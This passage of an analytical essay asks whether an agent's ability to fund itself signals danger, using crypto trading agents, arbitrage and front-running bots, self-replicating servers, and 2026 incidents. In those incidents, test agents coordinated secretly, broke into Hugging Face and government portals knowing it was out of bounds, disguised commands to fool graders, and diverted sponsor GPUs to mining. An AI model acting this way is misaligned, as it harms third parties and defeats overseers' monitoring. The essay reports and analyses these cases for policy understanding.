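Only three of the ten traded with pooled funds. Two made passive investments, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades but didn't carry them out on their own. Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm that even the active ones were autonomous, because a blockchain records that a wallet made a trade but not whether a program or a person started it. Contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, the two main platforms for building such agents, told them that real autonomy was rare. The ElizaOS team said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

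Many of these projects did have their own token, which anyone could buy. A project also keeps a treasury, a wallet with the assets it invests, but the token's price depends on what buyers will pay, so its total market value can be far from the value of the treasury. The token of one agent, Axelrod, peaked at a total market value of $22.7 million, while the assets the agent managed never exceeded $2,244.

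Yu and colleagues then followed 11 projects whose treasuries they could observe, along with the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were up a combined $34.3 million and the token holders were down a combined $191.7 million. About 62 per cent of the wallets had lost money. The top 1 per cent of profitable wallets took 81.4 per cent of the gains, about $1.81 billion. The median holder lost money on nine projects and broke even on the other two, although the paper's summary gives a median loss for all 11.

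None of these figures is the bots' own income. The holders' gains and losses come from buying and selling the token, and the treasury figures leave out the cost of running the models and servers. The study therefore doesn't show whether any of the agents broke even, but it is good evidence that the money came from the people who bought the tokens.

The loss of $191.7 million also needs careful interpretation. About $166 million of it came from a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had fewer than 10,000 holders, if each project's average loss is multiplied by its number of holders. Yu and colleagues inferred purchases from changes in wallet balances, so they couldn't tell a purchase from a gift or a transfer. A founder who received free tokens when the price was high, and kept them while it collapsed, would count as having lost millions that he never spent. The typical holder lost little.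 The median loss on ai16z, the largest project, also known as Eliza, was just under $4.

Truth Terminal, an AI persona known for its social media posts and a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, shows how hard it is to sort these projects by funding. Yu and colleagues class it as an adviser rather than a trader. Its money came from GOAT and a private investment by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. By the time of the study, its treasury had lost money on investments, while GOAT's holders had a combined net gain of $24.1 million, though more than half of them had lost money. The agent looks rich if token proceeds count as revenue, but subsidized if they count as contributions from supporters.

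Token sales are better counted as investment than as income. An agent that counted them as income would pass the break-even test on the day its token launched, before it had done any work, and buyers who hope to resell at a higher price are investors in the agent more than customers. Likewise, the survival of a line of agents on Spore.fun may show only that people were willing to speculate on its tokens.

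Token-funded agents are therefore poor examples of harmless bots that support themselves, because most don't act alone, outsiders supply the money, and many of them lose some of it. Yu and colleagues compare the distribution of gains with that of Ponzi schemes, but say they are describing a pattern, not accusing anyone of designing it. The losses don't support the resource test either, because they came from speculation on a story about AI, and a project could have caused them with an agent that did almost nothing.

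### A script that profits from price gaps

Yu and colleagues excluded bots that people run for themselves with open-source programs such as Hummingbot and Freqtrade. Those are a better place to look for a bot that quietly covers its costs, since there is no token to sell. One common strategy, arbitrage, doesn't need a language model. The bot buys something where it is cheap and immediately sells it where it costs more.

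Here is how it works on a blockchain exchange, with invented numbers. The exchange has a pool of 1,000 coins and $100,000, which the pool's owners deposited so that other people could trade against it. A program sets the price with a fixed rule, that the number of coins *x* multiplied by the number of dollars *y* must stay the same after each trade:

$$x \cdot y = 1{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 100{,}000{,}000$$

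One coin therefore costs about $100 at first. Suppose the price on other exchanges then rises to $102.01. A bot pays $1,000 into the pool, which then holds $101,000. Under the rule, the number of coins must fall to 100,000,000 ÷ 101,000, or about 990.1, so the bot receives about 9.9 coins. It sells them on another exchange for $1,010, a gain of $10. A pool fee of 0.3 per cent would cost the bot $3, and a blockchain transaction fee might cost another $1. The remaining $6 would pay for 12 days of a script that costs 50 cents a day to run.

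The bot's $10 comes from the pool's owners. If nobody had traded, their coins and dollars would have been worth $202,010 at the new price, and after the trade they are worth $202,000. But the owners would have lost that money to whoever noticed the gap first, and the trading fees they collect partly compensate them for this, so the loss seems at most a minor cost of running a pool. The trade also brings the pool's price into line with the rest of the market, so the next customer who sells coins there gets a fair price.

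A small change to the script makes the bot more harmful. On many blockchains anyone can see an order before it goes through. Suppose the bot sees that a customer is about to spend $1,000 in the same pool, with the price back at $100. The bot spends $1,000 first, which raises the price. The customer's purchase raises it further, and the bot then sells its coins back. Before fees, the bot makes about $20. The customer gets 9.71 coins instead of 9.90 and is about $20 poorer. Yu and colleagues note that investment agents with public wallets are vulnerable to this trick, known as front-running, because other traders can anticipate what they will do.

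Both scripts cost the same to run and both fund themselves. The front-runner makes more profit, but it takes that money from someone who only placed an order. A resource test would treat the two scripts alike. If the test required a minimum surplus, it might catch only the front-runner, but because of its larger profit rather than the harm to the trader. Earnings from either script are also limited because every bot watching the same pool competes for the same $10.

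### Servers that rent more servers

The arbitrage script stays on one machine. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed a program that also copies itself. Their system, EternalSeedBox, is a fleet of rented servers that share videos over BitTorrent, a method of passing files directly between users' computers. Each server has its own Bitcoin wallet and pays its rent through SporeStack, a marketplace where customers can rent and manage servers with Bitcoin. A person sets up the first server. From then on, each server works through a short list every 12 hours:

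1. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends all its money to the richest server it can find and waits for its own lease to end.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it has enough to spare, it rents a new server, installs the program there and hands over 40 per cent of the Bitcoin it has left after paying the costs.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

Each server has a number called caution, and may copy itself only if it could still cover 60 × (1 + caution) days of running costs afterwards. The first server has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days in reserve. Each new server inherits its parent's caution with a small random change.

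A person could follow the list by hand, and nothing on it requires a language model. Yet the program is designed to have a rough form of every ARA ability except giving up a failing strategy and trying another.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the unmodified program against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack's market. In one run they gave the fleet €10,000 and no further income. It grew to 33 servers, spent about €65 a day on average, and ran out of money on day 153. In another run they supplied simulated income, and the fleet kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Less cautious servers reproduced faster, and extra caution didn't help servers survive the periods without income.

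The fleet in the first run multiplied on money it had been given, so copying alone is not a sign of independence. The second run shows that the accounting works if income exceeds rent, but the replicas don't show whether real users would pay enough for freely licensed videos. Dogariu and Pouwelse present the simulations as a check to make before a large live deployment.

The fleet is also easier to stop than its design suggests. Every server checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any change it finds, so the developers can fix a mistake everywhere at once and could shut down every server the same way. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that a real deployment would have to guard against malicious changes, and a voting system to decide which changes the fleet accepts is under development. Until such a safeguard exists, anyone who gained control of the repository could run any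 code on several dozen servers with money in their wallets.

The content is harmless for a similar reason. Each server uses a text file listing about three million videos under Creative Commons licences, which allow sharing. With another list, the same program could distribute pirated films or more harmful material, and its income and costs might be the same.

### Which of these are true counterexamples

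A true counterexample has to cover its own costs and do little harm. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Its own income | Who paid the rest | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average iLands agent | At most a fifth of its tokens | Its owner and PawLogic | Strangers with full inboxes |
| Pip | $70 in about two days | Possibly nobody, for some months | The same strangers, slightly |
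| Schneier's correspondent | A target of $5.25 in a day | Its operator | Schneier, slightly |
| Token-funded trading agents | Unknown after costs | Token buyers and investors | Many of the same buyers |
| Arbitrage script (worked example) | $6 a trade after fees | Nobody | Owners of the pool, slightly |
| EternalSeedBox | Simulated | The experimenters | Nobody |

The arbitrage script is the best example of a self-funding bot that does little harm, and EternalSeedBox would be another if people paid for the service. Neither is an AI agent, so a defender of the resource test could fairly reply that the test was meant only for agents built on capable language models. Of the agents in the table that are built that way, only Pip has a good claim to have covered its own costs, and then only for a period and thanks to publicity. Automaton would be another candidate if it earned enough to cover its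 costs.

So the first objection is logically sound but has few live examples among AI agents. This could change quickly. An iLands agent needs only 23 cents a day, so if the agents' work got modestly better, or people became modestly more willing to buy it, thousands of subsidized agents would become self-funding. This would make them no more dangerous, and they might send fewer emails.

None of these cases shows an agent using its own earnings to multiply outside a simulation. iLands grew from the 27,000 agents in Tang's post to more than 81,000 by 25 September because people kept creating agents. By 23 October the number had fallen below 78,000. The nuisance seems to have grown with the number of agents and their access to email, whatever they earned. None of the agents turned to crime to cover its costs, and the request for Barnett's data, the nearest thing to a dangerous act, had no reported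 financial motive. But iLands had been open for less than three months by then, and an agent that drifts towards fraud because honest work doesn't pay might need much longer.

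## Agents that broke into outside systems while their developers paid

The bots that come closest to covering their own costs have mostly just wasted a little of strangers' time. In the same summer, AI companies disclosed that agents with no income had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies had paid for all of the agents' running time and had not wanted the break-ins.

### The attack on Hugging Face

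In July 2026, agents taking a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI left out the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The company paid for the models and the servers, and the agents earned nothing.

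Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks kept looking for another way to pass. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal server and discovered they could leave notes for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

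Many of them wanted to fool the program that marked the test, which they wrongly believed would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they got by cheating. To learn how it worked, they looked for records of earlier tests, which they hoped to find on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The break-in began the next morning, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, to help the group. OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for ready-made answers, but neither motive involved money.

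The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They collected passwords for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test, according to Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own technical report, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things". The company found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild servers, replace passwords and hire outside investigators.

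The agents' behaviour also fits badly with the worry that an agent short of money will turn to crime to survive. OpenAI's agents had nothing to pay for, and METR found that some deliberately risked their own tasks to gain information for the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. The pressure on them seems to have come from training and the broken tasks, since 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

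Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked the simulated systems of outside companies, while Anthropic's ordinary models did this much less. The experiment did not depend on who paid for the computing.

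Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Activity had already fallen on 12 July, when many runs ended at the same time for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it did not know which model had powered the agents and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that agents were attacking OpenAI's own servers. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realized it was responsible on 20 July, when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

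### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

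In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

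Mythos 5 tried to get money for only one purpose, which was to buy a phone number so it could register the email address it needed to publish its package. It tried several ways of getting the money, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number, and published the package. An evaluator testing whether the agent could earn money would have recorded a failure minutes or hours before its code ran on other people's computers.

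The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found all three by 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had reason to think the targets were part of an exercise. A month later it judged the models more harshly, writing that they may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that one had been willing to do harm to achieve a narrow goal. It also acknowledged another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

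OpenAI's continuing review turned up an older case in Australia. On 18 June, an unreleased model searching for answers during an evaluation got into a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company learned of the access in August and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September.

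OpenAI's agents entered at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. These are unlikely to be isolated accidents at two companies, since METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

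### The payer as a brake

People who favour a resource test can accept these facts and still defend the test by arguing that every one of these agents had a payer who could be found, held responsible and made to stop.

There is good evidence for this reply. On 16 July, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but did not know whose it was. If the agents had belonged to nobody, the investigation might have ended there. Because OpenAI was paying for them, it had the logs, passwords and models, as well as a reputation to protect. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also sent an executive to Sydney to apologise, and told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day.

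Legal responsibility is less certain. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Australia's government is still considering whether the breach of the Medicare portal broke its laws. So far, the developers who paid for the agents have mostly apologized, made repairs and paid for their own reviews.

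The delays are a bigger problem for the reply.

| | Harm began | Developer knew | Developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, where it could reach them |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

An owner can cut off an agent's money only after finding out that something is wrong, and the bill doesn't show it, because an agent attacking Hugging Face uses the same model and servers as one doing its assigned task. The argument for the test also assumed that victims would know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know for a week, two of Anthropic's three victims didn't know that anything had happened, and Medicare's operator needed an email from the intruder's owner to find out.

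OpenAI moved quickly once it understood that it had a serious problem. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. But agents had first extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert. Stopping the runs instantly would have shortened the time between that first extraction and the shutdown by only about 3 per cent. The attack had already been over for six days when the alert came.

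These agents were stoppable in the sense used so far, since OpenAI could have halted them at any time and did so after it learned what they had done. A payer therefore limits the harm only after someone discovers it. The definition of stoppable must also require that whoever can halt the agent would find out in time.

Finding such runs is also expensive, because there were only six in 141,006 and each run can be very long. METR's investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model, which OpenAI provided free of charge, to analyse some 1,300 transcripts. They still describe the AI programs that did most of the reading as often unreliable. A large AI company can afford this work, but a small firm that rents a capable agent would struggle to, even though it can stop paying for the agent just as easily.

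The agents also made their transcripts less reliable by working out how to show one command while running a different one. METR found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All those it found were small tests aimed at the program that marked the tasks, not at human investigators. OpenAI says that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs that its monitors read, but this seems inconsistent with METR's finding that some of the transcripts it received had altered outputs. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

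### When the payer knows and carries on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the software server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

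The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, repaired it and restarted the security tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart and reached Hugging Face's systems four days after it.

Here the payer could have stopped the agents and knew part of what they were doing, yet chose to continue. The decision is easier to understand given that stopping a test delays results the developer needs before it can release a model, while the risk of continuing falls on the owner of whatever server the agents find next, who has no say. OpenAI's staff didn't know that Hugging Face was in danger, and according to the report, the people in charge of responding to incidents didn't see the importance of the message board. But a payer will often have to decide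 on partial knowledge, and its own interests then favour carrying on.

Both companies paused afterwards. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of the training, as well as the evaluations, with new monitoring that blocks an attempted escape before it happens. Some environments remained closed until staff could check them by hand. The advantage of having a payer is that one decision stopped thousands of agents at once and allowed time for repairs, which no authority could have ordered if each agent had paid its own hosting bill.

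A pause by one company also gives its competitors time to gain on it. Anthropic wrote in the same post that the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Whoever pays for an agent is more likely to stop it when they would lose little by doing so, as with a shopkeeper's email assistant, than when agents are central to their business.

A developer that pays for its agents and wants to stop them may still miss some. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down every running version of the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another one still in use. Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that agents in the earlier attack had left in the software server's storage, and used them to regain administrator control.

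### Stolen and diverted computing power

A defender of the resource test could also argue that OpenAI's agents may have been funding themselves, if stolen computing power counts. The test covers computing power as well as money, and the agents did obtain some. On 9 July they began running their own code on a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and they used it as a base for reaching other systems. Two days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

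Whether the agents were still subsidized depends on how much of their operating cost the stolen machines covered. These machines mainly ran small scripts that fetched instructions and sent back results, while OpenAI paid to run the models, which are the expensive part. Suppose, with invented prices, that each of the 700 agents cost $5 an hour in model use and each of the 41 hijacked server processes was worth 50 cents an hour. Model use would then have cost $3,500 an hour, and the agents would have taken about $20 an hour from Hugging Face, well under 1 per cent of that. If OpenAI had stopped paying, the agents would have stopped within moments. On this reading they were still subsidized, and the counterexample stands.

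The defender could drop the requirement that an agent cover its costs and treat any unauthorised use of computing power as a warning sign. That rule would have given a useful warning on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, if somebody had been watching. But running commands on a computer without its owner's permission is a break-in, so the rule would be detecting break-ins, and checking the agent's finances would add nothing. The rule would also miss agents that only read data. By the published accounts, the agent in the Medicare portal took statistics but no computing power.

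Agents can also take computing power from their own sponsor. The best-known example is ROME, an experimental agent that a research team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training, which drew press coverage in early 2026. The developers wrote in their paper that a company firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but training records showed that the alerts coincided with the agent running code. Without being told to, it had diverted some of the graphics processors assigned to its training to mining cryptocurrency. The developers said this raised their costs but gave no amount, so the sums in press reports are unreliable.

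ROME sought resources although Alibaba was already paying for everything it needed, so an agent's need for money is a poor predictor of whether it will try to get some. That counts against waiting until agents support themselves. But a test of ROME's skill at breaking into networks might have cleared it, while a test for unrequested attempts to gain resources would have caught it.

Whether ROME was funding itself depends on how the stolen processor hours are priced. Suppose a processor rents for $2 an hour and mines 10 cents' worth of coins in that time. An agent that had to pay the rent would lose $1.90 an hour and fail the break-even test. If the processor is counted as free because somebody else gets the bill, the same agent doing the same thing makes 10 cents an hour and passes. The sensible price is $2, since that is what the hour costs somebody, so mining on a sponsor's hardware is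 theft that also loses money.

A more radical version of the test would count computing time as stolen whenever an agent uses it against its sponsor's wishes. OpenAI, for example, paid for 700 agents to take a test, and the result was an attack on Hugging Face. Under this definition, the agents in the Hugging Face, Medicare portal and Alibaba cases were all running on stolen computing power, so they would no longer be counterexamples.

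But applying the rule would then require knowing what each sponsor wanted and what each agent was doing, and an inspector who knew both would no longer need the accounts. The rule would also give the wrong answer for an obedient agent. If a gang pays an agent to break into a hospital's network and it obeys, every hour it uses is authorised and paid for, so the rule would class it as an ordinary tool.

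## Agents paid for by states, criminals and private backers

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to stop their agents, and did so once they understood what the agents had done. Other sponsors want the harm, profit from it or never check what their agent is doing. A gang that pays for an agent to break into a hospital, for example, will not stop paying when the break-in succeeds. Anyone hoping to stop an agent with a sponsor like this has to turn to somebody else, such as the company that sells the model.

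### Espionage through a commercial model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including big technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

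Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A person entered a target, and the group's software split the attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, but a person had to approve the attack itself, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to copy. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

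Many outsiders doubted this account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some researchers called it "made up" and others accused Anthropic of overstating the incident. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let them look for the same intruder in their own systems. Anthropic admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

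If the sceptics are right about the AI's share of the work, GTG-1002 was an ordinary hacking campaign sped up by AI, and so a weak example of a dangerous agent. Later evidence makes the account more plausible without confirming the percentages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives indicators of compromise for several new cases and describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that had automated even more. Its agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

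Neither group needed its agents to earn anything, because an intelligence service pays for information out of a budget. A test based on revenue would therefore have classed the agents as ordinary tools. Anthropic was the only check on the GTG-1002 operation, and it spent ten days banning accounts while it worked out the operation's extent. A state that loses its accounts can open others under new names or switch to a model that no company can withdraw.

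### Malware that asks a model for instructions

Russian hackers seem to have chosen such a model in July 2025, when Ukrainian government agencies received emails that claimed to come from a ministry official. An attachment contained LAMEHUG, a program disguised in some versions as an image generator. According to CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, LAMEHUG sends fixed prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a freely available model from Alibaba, and runs the commands it returns (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It uses these commands to list details of the computer and its network and to copy the user's documents into one folder, then sends everything to the attackers.

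Cybersecurity Help's *APT28 targets Ukrainian defense sector using AI-powered Lamehug malware* reports that CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also names APT28 and describes Lamehug as the first malware Google had seen query a language model in live operations.

LAMEHUG barely counts as an agent, because its requests are fixed in advance and don't depend on what it finds. Its funding is still relevant, because the attackers may not have paid for the model. LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, and Google thinks it probably used stolen access tokens.

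Google has also found PROMPTFLUX, malware that tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. One version prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire code every hour to avoid detection. Google considered the malware experimental and unable to compromise a victim's computer. Google did not tie it to a particular group, but the file names suggested that its creators wanted money. Its Gemini access key was in its code, so cancelling that key would stop every copy carrying it from using Gemini.

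Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on a phone's screen and receives instructions for where to tap or swipe. If somebody blocks its Gemini keys, its operators can replace them remotely.

By November 2026 state-linked groups were also using attack frameworks in which several agents scan a target, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a China-linked group building its own framework, probably for espionage. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a suspected North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group altered the settings of its victims' copies of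 Claude Code, which the victims were paying for, so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor.

### Whose income a ransom is

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts help fund its government, so these attackers want revenue, as criminals do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. People were still closely directing the extortion.

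A year later agents were doing much more of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several suspected members of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another operator broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

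The agents were working to bring in revenue, but the revenue didn't go to them. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and handled the monetization. An agent earns for itself if the money goes into an account that pays its own costs, and for its operator if the operator takes the money and decides how much to spend on the agent. In a hypothetical case, an extortion agent costs $2,000 a month to run and brings in $50,000, all of which its operator takes. The agent is self-funding if the test counts all the revenue it brings in, but not if the test counts only what it earns for itself.

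| Agent | Who gets the money | Counting all revenue | Counting only the agent's own account | If the operator goes to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang's extortion agent | The gang | Self-funding | Subsidized | It stops when the bills go unpaid |
| The same agent with its own wallet | The agent | Self-funding | Self-funding | It continues while ransoms come in |
| A state's espionage agent | Nobody | Subsidized | Subsidized | A colleague takes over |

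A test that counts all revenue gives the same result for the gang's agent and the agent with its own wallet, although an arrest would probably stop only the gang's. A test that counts only money in the agent's own account distinguishes them, but it classes the gang's agent as an ordinary tool. The gang doesn't have to hide anything to get that result, because it wanted the ransom in its own account anyway.

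An operator's money can also help an agent spread faster. In the earlier example, a self-funded copy needed ten days to save enough for one successor. A gang with $6,000 can start 100 copies on the first day. If the copies lose money, the gang can cover the losses with income from its other crimes.

The source of the income is no better a guide to whether an agent is dangerous, because a criminal's income can look legitimate to an auditor. Companies pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters operators claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two firms that the same operator had broken into and extorted.

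Victims also paid for some of these agents. When the operators found a victim's access keys for AI models, they switched their attacks to those keys, and one stolen key powered attacks on other organisations for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, automated this switch. An agent running on somebody else's key would keep its access to the model until the key's owner noticed the charges, even if the operator were arrested or the gang's accounts were frozen.

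### Patrons, causes and the price of an agent

A private backer needs very little money to run an agent. At a dollar an hour, running one continuously costs $730 a month, or $8,760 a year. A hobbyist who runs one for two hours every evening pays about $60 a month, and a hundred supporters of a cause could keep one running continuously for $7.30 a month each.

In April 2023 an anonymous hobbyist gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but the models of the time could do little more. A lone hacktivist got much further in the spring of 2026. Anthropic describes how this French speaker, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, news media and research institutes and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a campaign-management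 platform. This led to a set of dark web sites where anyone could look up people connected to the targeted political movement by name.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched published software packages for keys left there by mistake, then rotated among them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Attackers also get free access to models by signing up for one trial after another, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Help Net Security reports that victims of stolen model access have faced charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases.

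Attackers can also get software for free. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source security testing framework, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and energy since at least August.

It is less clear how much a large budget still helps. CyberScoop summarises Anthropic's September report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says well-resourced state hackers keep an "edge" in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. Costello is probably right about operations that take years, though the hacktivist needed only a month.

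A regulator applying the resource test would have to tell a patron from a customer. One way is to compare the payment with the market price of what the payer received. If an admirer pays $500 for a poem that other agents sell for $5, then $5 is income and $495 is a gift. This works for goods with a market price, but not for a persona whose fans pay to keep it talking.

Another way is to leave out the largest payer. Suppose an agent costs $24 a day and takes in $30, of which $20 comes from one enthusiast. Without him it has $10 and can't cover its costs, so it is subsidized. But he could send the same $20 from 20 cryptocurrency wallets, a dollar from each, and he would seem to be 20 separate customers. Tax authorities have a similar problem telling gifts from payments. The US Supreme Court held in 1960 that a gift, for tax purposes, comes from "detached and disinterested generosity", so an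 inspector has to consider the giver's motive, but nobody can question the owner of an anonymous wallet.

How hard an agent is to stop, though, depends more on how many people pay for it than on what they get in return. A court can order a single patron to stop paying. Five hundred donors who each give $1.50 a month are about as hard to reach as 500 customers, and the agent survives if a few of them lose interest. An agent with that many donors is durable in the way that worries the test's defenders, even if it never sells anything.

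### A worm that did not need its ransom

Long before language models, software spread and did enormous damage without funding itself. The American and British governments blame Russia's military for NotPetya, a program that entered companies in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread between computers by itself, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, and scrambled their disks. It demanded $300 in Bitcoin from each victim, but paying didn't bring the files back.

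NotPetya's ransom account received about $10,000, while a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, about a million times as much. NotPetya would have spread just as far if nobody had paid, because every copy ran on a victim's computer and cost its makers nothing. Its makers couldn't recall it, and it also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

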